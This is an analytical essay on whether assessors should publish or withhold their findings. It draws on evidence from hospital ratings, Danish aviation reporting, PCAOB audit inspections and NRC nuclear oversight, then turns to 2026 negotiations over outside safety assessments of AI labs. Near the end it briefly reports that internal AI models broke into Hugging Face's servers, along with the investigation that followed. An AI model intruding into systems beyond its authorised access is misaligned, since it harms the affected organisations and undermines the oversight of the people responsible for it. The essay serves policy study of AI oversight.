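*A pivotal moment* (2024), a report by the trusts' membership body, NHS Providers, found that most of the trust leaders who commented on the CQC's one-word ratings wanted to move away from them. They thought one word was too simple for an organisation as large as a trust, demoralising for staff and confusing for patients. A trust can have an excellent cancer service and a dangerous maternity unit, and an average of the two would mislead patients of both. Some leaders found the ratings clear and helpful, but even they tended to want more frequent updates or an accompanying explanation.

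The chair of one trust thought that school inspections had already shown how inadequate one-word judgements are. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, used the same four words until the government announced in September 2024 that Ofsted would stop giving state schools a single overall grade. Pressure for change had grown after Ruth Perry, a primary school head teacher in Reading, took her own life in January 2023 while waiting for Ofsted to publish a report that downgraded her school from outstanding to inadequate. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The inspectors had rated most aspects of the school good, but judged its leadership inadequate because of weaknesses in how it protected children, and that judgement determined the overall grade.

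The case shows that in a small organisation, a public grade for leadership can be a verdict on one identifiable person. The Dutch central bank avoids this by keeping its findings about boards private. England still publishes its findings about schools, but has changed their form. Since November 2025, Ofsted's report cards have graded several aspects of a school separately, on a five-point scale, with no overall verdict. Parents can still see that a school's leadership is weak, but also that its teaching is good. The change may not help a head teacher much if the school's leadership receives the lowest grade.

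Defenders of simple grades reply that the public pays for these services, depends on them and deserves a clear answer. A family with a few days to find a care home for a parent leaving hospital may not read a long report on each option. Clear grades are also harder for an organisation to spin than a long narrative, which nearly always contains a favourable sentence it can quote. Dash thought replacing the overall grade with a "balanced scorecard" could make the separate questions clearer, but said this had to be weighed against patients' need for something straightforward.

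The evidence gives this reply some support for care homes, where people say they use the grades, much less for maternity units, and less still for culture. When clinical results are good, a single overall grade can hide the fact that staff are frightened, so a reader who cares about culture needs a separate grade for it, and preferably the findings behind that grade. After its consultation, the CQC decided to keep its four rating words, the overall ratings for individual hospitals and the separate leadership grade for each trust. It had asked whether to bring back an overall grade for trusts or stop giving hospitals one, but respondents did not agree on what should replace the current system.

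## What happened where public and private reporting were compared?

The CQC publishes its grades for NHS trusts, so nobody can check how a similar trust would have responded to the same grade given privately. Studies elsewhere that come closer to this comparison mostly concern death rates, waiting times or exam results. In these, publication usually seems to have made organisations work harder on the published measures, sometimes in harmful ways. There is less evidence on how publication affects whether people speak up. The best comes from Danish aviation, where reports of safety incidents fell by half after the authorities had to release them.

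### Three groups of hospitals in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys healthcare jointly, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It showed whether each hospital had fewer deaths and complications than expected, about as many, or more. The report came with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes. It listed the best hospitals at the top, under a band of colour.

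In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler built an experiment around a public report on 24 Wisconsin hospitals. They randomly divided the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups and sent private performance reports to only one. The 24 hospitals in the public report also received detailed private reports, so comparing them with the private-report group shows what publication adds to private feedback. About nine months later, the researchers asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. The study covered 115 hospitals, after seven were dropped for inadequate data. *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005) describes the hospitals' results over the following two years.

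Scores varied most in maternity care, which therefore provides most of the evidence.

| | Public and private report | Private report only | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
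| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

Hospitals saw bleeding after birth as a major cause of the poor scores. Hospitals that received only a private report knew as much about their own performance as the publicly rated ones, but most reported no work on reducing it.

The study has weaknesses. The 24 publicly rated hospitals were the ones in the Alliance's area, and the Alliance's earlier efforts may have made them more responsive. Only eight of them had poor maternity scores. When the researchers compared average changes in maternity scores across all hospitals and adjusted for size, the public and private groups improved about equally, and both did better than the hospitals with no report. The main reason the public group did no better than the private one was that one of its hospitals, a large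 regional one, had got worse. Without that hospital, the public group improved more, but excluding a hospital after seeing the results is not very convincing. Publication probably helped the weakest hospitals, but its effect on the rest is less certain.

Publication seems to have worked by making managers at low-scoring hospitals worry about their public image, rather than by driving patients away. Hibbard and colleagues looked at 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. Most local doctors worked with a single hospital, so patients who wanted to switch would have had to change doctors too. The managers had reason to worry about their image. Before the report, 40% of the people surveyed could name a lower-rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, and two years later 46% still could. This effect on reputation is relevant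 to AI labs, whose customers may have little reason to leave over a poor safety culture.

Publication also caused resentment. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals thought less of the data than managers elsewhere did, and those with the worst maternity scores were the most dismissive. Angry managers couldn't withhold the data, because it came from records the state already held, but an AI lab that resented its last assessment could refuse the next one. Hospital managers could still change how they recorded cases, and 15% of the hospitals in the public report expected their scores to improve only because of such changes.

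### A different result in Ontario

In *Public versus private institutional performance reporting*, Guru, Fremes and colleagues (2006) followed 67,693 patients who had heart bypass surgery in Ontario between 1991 and 2002. Hospitals there received no reports on their death rates until 1994. They then received confidential reports for five years, and from 1999 the reports were public.

Deaths within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 29% between the first period and the second, but did not fall further once the reports became public. While the reports were confidential, deaths in hospital also fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada, so a national improvement in surgery does not fully explain the drop. Guru and colleagues suggest that confidential reports were enough in a public system where hospitals hardly compete for patients.

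The order of the reforms may have mattered, because by 1999 the hospitals had probably made the easiest improvements, which left less for publication to achieve. Surgeons also have strong professional reasons to act on a high death rate, even if it isn't published. A manager who learns privately that staff fear them may be less eager to respond.

### England and Wales go separate ways

Bevan and Wilson's *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?* (2013) treats differences in public reporting between England and Wales as natural experiments. The two countries ran their schools and hospitals in much the same way until political devolution in 1999. In 2001 Wales stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools' results, while England kept them. From 2001 to 2005 England also gave each hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars, and Wales did nothing similar.

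Without the league tables, Welsh pupils fell behind English ones by an average of almost two GCSE grades each, according to the University of Bristol's research summary, *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*. Pupils take GCSE exams at about 16, usually in several subjects, so this is like dropping from a B to a D in one subject. Schools with the poorest and least able pupils fell furthest behind. The effect was no larger where schools competed more for pupils, which suggests that schools cared about embarrassment as well as enrolment.

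*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared hospital waiting lists in England and Wales over seven years. England lowered its limit on waits for planned admissions in steps from 18 months to nine. Relative to Wales, the 18-, 15- and 12-month limits eliminated longer waits at a typical English trust, and the nine-month limit cut waits of nine to twelve months by 67%.

Hospitals achieved part of this by making other patients wait longer. More people waited between three and nine months, and without that increase the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Besley and colleagues found little sign that other care suffered. They think this is partly because the star ratings also depended on inspections, death rates and surveys of patients and staff, so a hospital that neglected everything except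 waiting times risked being caught.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of publication than it seems. Twelve trusts received no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars got more independence. In Wales, people thought that hospitals that missed their targets would get extra money, and the government let some trusts miss them without telling the public. The study therefore compares public ratings backed by dismissals with a system that appeared to reward failure. Bevan and Wilson attribute the improvement mainly to reputation, but fear of dismissal could explain much of it. The schools comparison is more useful here because the change was in the publication of the tables.

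### Two reviews of the evidence

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, looked for studies of what happens when health services publish performance data. Its 2018 review, *Impact of public release of performance data*, covers the 12 that met its standards. Four assigned groups of people or organisations at random, six tracked trends before and after publication, and two made weaker comparisons.

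The reviewers concluded that publication may make little or no difference to where patients go, what doctors and hospitals decide, or how well providers perform, although only one study, of 82 providers, measured performance directly. Five studies suggested that publication may slightly improve some outcomes for patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of all these results as low, which means better research could easily change them. They found no evidence on whether publication causes harm, so harm can't be ruled out. They concluded that the research was inadequate to guide policy directly.

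Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) were more positive in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*. They excluded the studies with the weakest methods, reviewed the remaining 45, and found moderate evidence that publication encourages efforts to improve and leads to better clinical outcomes. The reviewers disagree partly because they graded the evidence differently. Prang and colleagues called it moderate if more than half of the relevant studies found a significant benefit. A Cochrane grade reflects how far the studies can be trusted, so evidence would not get a high grade just because most of a set of weak studies found a benefit.

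Neither review settles the choice between public and private reporting. Both examine whether publication has an effect, but a hospital that improves after publication might have improved just as much after seeing the same figures in private. The evidence from Wisconsin and Ontario is therefore especially valuable, despite its flaws.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

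Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. That result alone would suggest that surgery was getting safer, but surgeons can turn down risky operations. Dranove and colleagues also looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group surgeons can't select, whether or not they later had the operation.

The researchers found that surgeons had started operating on healthier people. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see warning signs that aren't in the statistics, and may reasonably fear that one or two unlucky deaths will make their rate look bad if they have done few operations. In an earlier survey the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

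Sicker patients did worse as a result. The researchers counted heart attack patients as sicker if they had been in hospital during the previous year. Publication raised the share of these patients who returned with heart failure by roughly two percentage points, and repeat heart attacks also increased. The sicker patients were less likely to have angioplasty, the main alternative to bypass surgery, and in one version of the analysis more of them died.

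One benefit was that the sickest patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The study covers only the first few years, and the researchers warn that publication might do more good later, as hospitals improve and weak surgeons stop operating. But it shows that a published measure can improve while the people it is meant to protect end up worse off.

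Managers at a lab with a published culture score would face a similar temptation. They could steer the assessor away from a troubled team, or avoid hiring people with a reputation for complaining. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation, so that doctors can't choose which patients are counted. An assessor could similarly pick interviewees from a complete staff list and include people who had recently left.

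### What happened to incident reports in Denmark

Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about near misses that nobody else noticed, so aviation authorities rely on them to report what went wrong, including their own mistakes. These reports resemble safety culture interviews much more than hospital death rates do.

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law required the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of such reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). The accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

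Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference, describes the new system. Pilots, controllers and some other staff must report certain incidents, and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol use. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality can be punished.

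The number of reports from pilots rose by more than 75% over the first two years, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Controllers also reported many incidents of a kind that the authority had not heard about before. The authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002.

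It isn't clear how much of the increase was due to confidentiality, because the duty to report and the immunity took effect at the same time. The threat of fines alone might have produced more reports. The earlier fall in reporting is better evidence of publicity's effect, since it followed the release of the reports and preceded the new law. But reports made before 2001 could also be used to prosecute people, and pilots may have feared that more than press coverage.

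A Dutch case shows how much the fear of prosecution can discourage reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet aborted take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reported in Flight International that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. That fall was as large as the Danish one, but the cause was a prosecution rather than the publication of reports.

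Danish air traffic control protects staff who file reports from their managers as well as from the public. Staff put their reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give a person's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or a problem with the person's competence.

Denmark's aviation authority also publishes an annual report that omits names. In 2004 the report began to include more analysis and an account of what the authority had done in response. For example, when reports showed a risk of aircraft entering runways by mistake, the authority ran a safety campaign for pilots, airports and flying clubs. Christensen writes that the figures for private flying gradually improved.

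### From hospital records to staff interviews

None of these studies measured both how much people disclosed and how many problems organisations fixed, so combining results from different places gives only a rough estimate of publication's overall effect. Among the Wisconsin hospitals with poor maternity scores, seven of eight improved with a public report and about a third with only a private one, so publication made improvement about 2.6 times as likely. If publication also halved what people told an assessor, as it may have done in Denmark, organisations in the earlier two-factor model would still fix about 30% more problems than with private reporting. But if publication added nothing to private feedback, as in Ontario, the same loss of candour would halve the number fixed.

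The Wisconsin results may be too optimistic a guide to AI labs. Hospitals can reduce bleeding after birth by following established medical practice, but a lab whose engineers are afraid to object to a release has no equally clear remedy. Hibbard and colleagues also think publication works best when the report is widely read, readers can see at once who did well and badly, and organisations expect another report soon. Journalists would probably cover a ranking of AI labs widely, but a ranking simple enough to understand at a glance would leave out most of what an assessor had learned about culture.

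The Danish figures probably overstate how much publishing a culture assessment would reduce candour. The authority had to release what was in individual reports, while an assessor would normally publish only findings drawn from many interviews. Pilots were also describing their own mistakes, for which they could be prosecuted, whereas an engineer who says that managers ignored a warning is mostly describing what other people did wrong.

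An assessor could test whether publication changes what staff say by randomly dividing a large lab's staff into two groups and giving both the same anonymous survey. It would truthfully tell one group that it would publish their combined answers and the other that only the board would see theirs. Any large difference between the groups' answers would show how much the prospect of publication changes what people are willing to say in a survey. Interviews might give a different result, because an interviewer knows who is speaking.

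## Can findings stay private at first and be published if nothing changes?

Publication probably made weak hospitals in Wisconsin work harder, but it may also have halved incident reporting in Danish aviation. An assessor could try to avoid this trade-off by keeping a finding private at first and publishing it only if the organisation fails to act. US law has applied this idea to auditors since 2002. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets and must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

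In the earlier two-factor model, which uses invented numbers, a threat to publish later would get 56% of problems fixed (0.8 × 0.7) if it kept both the candour of confidentiality and the pressure of publication. That is well above what either confidentiality or publication achieved alone. A real threat would do worse, because managers who doubt they can fix a problem in time still have a reason to hide it, and a company has less to fear from an assessor it expects to be lenient or slow.

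### How the 12-month rule works

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, the large audit firms had reviewed one another. Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, came out weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of AI companies.

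The PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, partly at random and partly by risk, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. They also examine the firm's quality control, including training, supervision and rules against conflicts of interest. At the largest firms they consider the "tone at the top", the message that leaders send through what they say and whom they promote. This part of an inspection is most like an assessment of safety culture.

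The resulting report has a public part, which describes failures in individual audits without naming the clients, and a private part, known as Part II, which contains criticisms of quality control. Section 104(g)(2) of the Act forbids the PCAOB to publish those criticisms at first. An early board also chose to leave clients' names and descriptions of firms' quality control systems out of public reports, as a board member explains in the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

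The firm then has 12 months to act. According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), annually inspected firms should send a preliminary plan within 60 days. By the deadline, the firm submits evidence of what it has done. PCAOB staff consider whether the firm has made a real change, whether that change addresses the criticism, is well designed and was made on time, and whether it works or is likely to. They make a recommendation to the board, which decides on each criticism separately.

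If the PCAOB is satisfied, the criticism stays secret. If not, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision in private. Unless the SEC overturns it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. The PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of the firms that failed to fix their problems in time.

### Deloitte in 2011

On 17 October 2011, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control, the first time it had done this to one of the Big Four, the firms that audit most large US companies. The criticisms came from a 2007 inspection and a report dated May 2008. They suggested that Deloitte's culture tolerated auditors who relied too heavily on what a client's managers told them and did too little critical analysis of their own. The Dutch central bank would have kept such a finding about a named firm's culture private.

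The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that such a release reflects only the board's judgment of whether the firm made enough progress in the 12 months after the report. The board does not compare the firm with others or consider what the firm did later. Deloitte's 12 months ended in May 2009, so a company choosing an auditor in October 2011 learned from the release that Deloitte had not done enough by a deadline 29 months earlier, but nothing about its culture in 2011.

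### Did audits improve, and did clients leave?

*No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018) tested whether the threat of publication alone had an effect. It examined what happened to annually inspected audit firms from 2007 to 2015 once the 12 months were over and the PCAOB could publish, which it did one to four years later than expected. Clients' accounts became more reliable, with less frequent corrections to accounts already published and smaller unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation. Audit fees fell over the same period, which the researchers interpret as a loss of reputation.

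These results suggest that firms improved before the public could read the criticisms. But the public part of each report had already been out for a year, and the period included a financial crisis, when many companies were trying to cut costs. It is hard to know how much of either change was due to the threat of publication.

Studies disagree about whether the release itself affects audit firms. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that firms lost market share after the PCAOB published its criticisms of them. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich's *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (2018) re-examined the question and accounted for the change in each firm's market share in the previous year, because a firm that was already losing clients might have lost more anyway. It found no evidence that clients reacted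 to the release.

Clients seem to have reacted before Part II, the confidential part of the report, was released. Firms criticized for their audit work lost market share after the public part appeared, and firms criticized for their management lost market share after the 12 months ended but before the release. Some clients may have asked to see the criticisms, since a firm is allowed to show Part II to a client's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor. By contrast, a bank can't release its rating without permission, and a nuclear company can't pass on INPO's reports.

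Outside the United States, publicly criticized auditors may have missed out on new clients. *Regulatory Oversight And Auditor Market Share* found that non-US auditors gained 4–6% in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, but those with public criticisms of their quality control gained nothing. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) examined 158 releases and found that, among small US firms, the number of published deficiencies affected decisions to give up registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies.

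None of these studies measured whether the initial secrecy made auditors more open with inspectors. Auditors have little choice about cooperating, because the Act requires it and the PCAOB can bar a firm that refuses. The research is therefore better evidence on whether the rule gets problems fixed than on whether it encourages candour.

### What counts as fixed?

A firm can keep a problem secret even if it has not fully solved it within 12 months. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* quotes the board's 2006 standard, which requires "substantial, good faith progress". A plan that runs past the deadline can count as such progress if the firm could not have completed it sooner.

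The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a 2026 staff document that the board has not approved, draws on decisions about 34 firms. Successful firms usually combined several measures, such as a new compulsory template, training that nearly everyone attended, and extra checks before an audit report went out. One unsuccessful firm asserted without evidence that all its staff exercised due care, and another sent only two of its seven partners to the relevant training.

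The PCAOB could accept strong measures even if inspectors later found the same problem again, and good inspection results did not make up for poorly designed measures. The board can therefore keep a criticism secret while the problem continues, or publish one that the firm fixed in the fifteenth month.

The board has reasons to judge effort as well as results. The next inspection may cover audits that began before a change took effect, and a firm's culture rarely changes within a year. If the board insisted on quick results, firms might choose whatever improved the figures fastest. But firms can also fake effort. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because its audit staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The training would have looked successful from the attendance records and test scores alone.

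The PCAOB has not accepted every improvement. Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY) require staff to report their financial holdings, so that nobody audits a company in which they have a stake. Both firms check samples of staff, and the PCAOB criticised both over the share of those sampled who had failed to report something. The figures are in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* (2025) and Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (2025).

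| Inspection year | Deloitte partners and principals | Deloitte managing directors and managers | EY managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| 2019 | 34% | 29% | 32% |
| 2020 | 25% | 39% | 26% |
| 2021 | 20% | 33% | Not reported |

EY had cut its managers' rate by almost half by 2020, but the board still published the criticism. Deloitte received the same criticism after four inspections in a row, so the threat of publication evidently did not get the problem adequately fixed within a year. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year programme that included technology to spot conflicts as they arose.

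The findings were published too late to add much pressure between those inspections. The PCAOB released its 2020 findings on Deloitte in July 2024 (Flook and Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems*) and its 2021 findings in February 2025.

### Waiting for a decision

The law sets a deadline for the firm to deal with the criticisms, but none for the board to decide whether it has. In a timeline from slides that PCAOB staff prepared in summer 2026, inspectors examine a large firm between April and August 2025, the PCAOB dates its report 31 March 2026, and the firm has until 31 March 2027 to deal with the criticisms. In the past, the board has taken between four months and three years after a firm's deadline to decide, so the public might not learn of an unfixed problem until 2030.

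The staff propose a target of four to nine months. Even then, the public would wait about two years from the inspection, long enough for an AI lab to release several generations of models.

An investor who sees no published criticism of a firm's quality control cannot tell whether inspectors found nothing, the firm fixed what they found, or the PCAOB has yet to decide. The public part of an inspection report doesn't help much. In its May 2026 report on Deloitte, for example, the PCAOB (2026) warns readers not to infer a quality control problem from failures in individual audits. Buslepp and colleagues worry that the delay leaves some people better informed than others, since clients seem to learn of the criticisms early.

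The PCAOB argues that the secrecy gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, and that publishing a criticism before the firm has had a chance to respond could mislead readers. These are good reasons to give the firm a year, but not to give the board up to three more years, although it spends some of that time in discussions with the firm.

### The rule in 2026

The rule still applies. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published further parts of two earlier reports because problems had not been fixed in time. But under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the new board eased its standard for firms' quality control in September.

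Audit firms may now find it easier to resist. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding suggested in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* that this could be a good time to contest findings, and it explained how to ask the SEC to review a decision that a problem remains unfixed.

In the public inspection results, the share of Big Four audits with serious failures fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, which has raised suspicions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, inspectors may have chosen easier audits, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings. Outsiders can't check which, because firms challenge draft findings in private.

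Leniency would be even harder to detect in decisions about Part II. If the board began to accept weaker fixes, the public would see fewer releases, just as it would if the firms had improved.

In August the PCAOB (2026) posted staff proposals for changing its inspections. The proposals would keep criticisms of a firm's quality control private at first but grade them by severity. The staff are also considering what more the PCAOB could legally publish when a firm fails to address a criticism. The board has not adopted the proposals.

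### When a nuclear plant performs badly

The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, publishes more about a plant's safety culture when the plant performs badly, even if the owner is already trying to fix the problems. The procedures date from 2006 and build on the NRC's five public performance categories. When a plant falls to the third category, inspectors check whether its safety culture contributed, and the NRC may ask the owner for an independent assessment. In the fourth, the NRC expects the owner to have outsiders assess the plant's safety culture, and NRC inspectors then do their own assessment.

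The NRC publishes its inspection report, including its conclusions about culture. The outside assessors' full report usually stays with the owner, so the public gets the regulator's account of the problems but not the interviews or detailed survey results.

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts fell to the fourth category in 2015. During the NRC's inspection in December 2016, an inspector accidentally sent a local campaigner an email meant for colleagues. The inspector wrote that the plant seemed overwhelmed by everyday operation and had a culture problem that talking would probably not solve. The official report, published in May 2017, was more measured, concluding that the plant was operating safely but still needed extra oversight. The NRC may have softened its view for publication, or the inspector may have written the email before the team had weighed all the evidence. The owner had already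 decided to close Pilgrim, so the case is weak evidence about whether publication improves a plant.

The NRC went further at Davis-Besse after workers found the hole in the reactor lid. In 2004 it ordered the owner to have outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years and submit the results, which the NRC put in its public library.

At Davis-Besse, though, the public assessments began only after the corrosion had nearly caused a serious accident. The NRC's categories depend mainly on equipment performance and inspection findings, so a plant with a poor culture can stay in the top category until something goes wrong. Nearly all reactors are now in that category, so the NRC's trigger applies to very few plants. The PCAOB, by contrast, can criticise quality control at any firm it inspects. But because the NRC publishes most of the evidence behind its categories, outsiders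 can usually see when a plant's performance should trigger an assessment.

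## Who now decides what the public learns from assessments of AI labs?

Each assessor of an AI lab negotiates with that lab over when the public may read its criticisms, whereas federal law settles this for criticisms of an audit firm's quality control. The terms for AI labs changed several times in 2026. By December, the assessors with the best terms could publish their conclusions, but the labs still had a large say in how much of the supporting evidence readers saw. Nearly all of these assessments concern models and the safeguards around them. Publishing what employees say about a lab's culture would be harder still, because at least one current agreement restricts the use of what staff say in conversation.

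### The first visits

In 2025, OpenAI controlled most of what the public learned from outsiders who tested its models before release. The company described its rules in survey answers published that July by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Pre-release testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on which of their results went into the system card, the safety document it issues with a new model. Anyone who tested a model independently after its release could publish freely.

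METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 gave an outsider much more access, but at first very few people saw the results. Anthropic received the METR staff member's 26-page report, and only some METR employees got a redacted version, according to METR (2026). More detailed findings came out in May in the Frontier Risk Report.

The second visit, when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which was already public. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR disclosed these limits, so readers could at least judge how far to trust the results.

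### What the chief executives promised

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to embedded evaluators, whether or not other labs did the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access, and days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedding evaluators.

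These promises left room for disagreement. A right to publish key findings may not include a right to publish the evidence behind them, and an assessor can have complete editorial independence over a report even after the company has removed many of the facts.

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to settle such questions in its open letter of 18 September. The signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and companies to have only a limited time to request redactions. They also wanted evaluators to be free to report their findings directly to a company's board, and to describe publicly their disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from these terms, though that doesn't make the terms unreasonable.

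The letter also asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. This matters for publication because the labs choose their assessors, and an assessor with an unrestricted right to publish may still soften a report if it expects not to be chosen again after an embarrassing one.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier labs. Accenture makes money by helping companies deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

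OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments four days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they give a lab time to fix problems before publication and let it request redactions. A delay is sensible for a security hole that a company can close in a week, but it would make less sense for a finding about culture. Staff may take years to trust their managers again, so a lab with an open-ended right to fix problems first could postpone publication almost indefinitely.

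### The October negotiations

Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the two people said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

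Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that assessors could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

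Anthropic's distinction between old and new firms has a practical justification, since a new firm may misread what it sees. But a right of approval also lets the company block an accurate report it dislikes, and it would affect the assessors whose independence readers have had the least chance to judge.

According to Reuters, the companies worried most that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the two sides discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Neither measure would do much harm to a test of a monitoring system, but a lab employee's presence would probably ruin an interview about whether managers punish dissent. Assessors limited to one lab at a time would also find it harder to compare labs' cultures.

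### The terms since then

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a six-person team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team has Anthropic's equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand. Anthropic also decides whether a given passage falls into one of those categories.

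Some press coverage emphasised the first half of this arrangement. According to the headline of Boero's article for French readers, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of their conclusions but less true of their evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, METR described Anthropic's redaction right as covering any non-public information and said that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative.

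A review that METR published on 20 October shows how much the formal terms had changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR's November team had extensive other data, and therefore much more that the company might want to keep private, so the lack of redactions in the earlier review does not show that the older terms were better for readers.

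OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors working under differing agreements: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will study at least one. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were internal. If Transluce found something similar during its six-week assessment, it would have to leave that out of its public report.

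The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. Managers who cut an unflattering passage must therefore expect directors to read it anyway. This discourages misuse of the right to redact, but how well it works depends on the directors, because every step in the dispute procedure Transluce describes leads to someone at OpenAI or its parent foundation.

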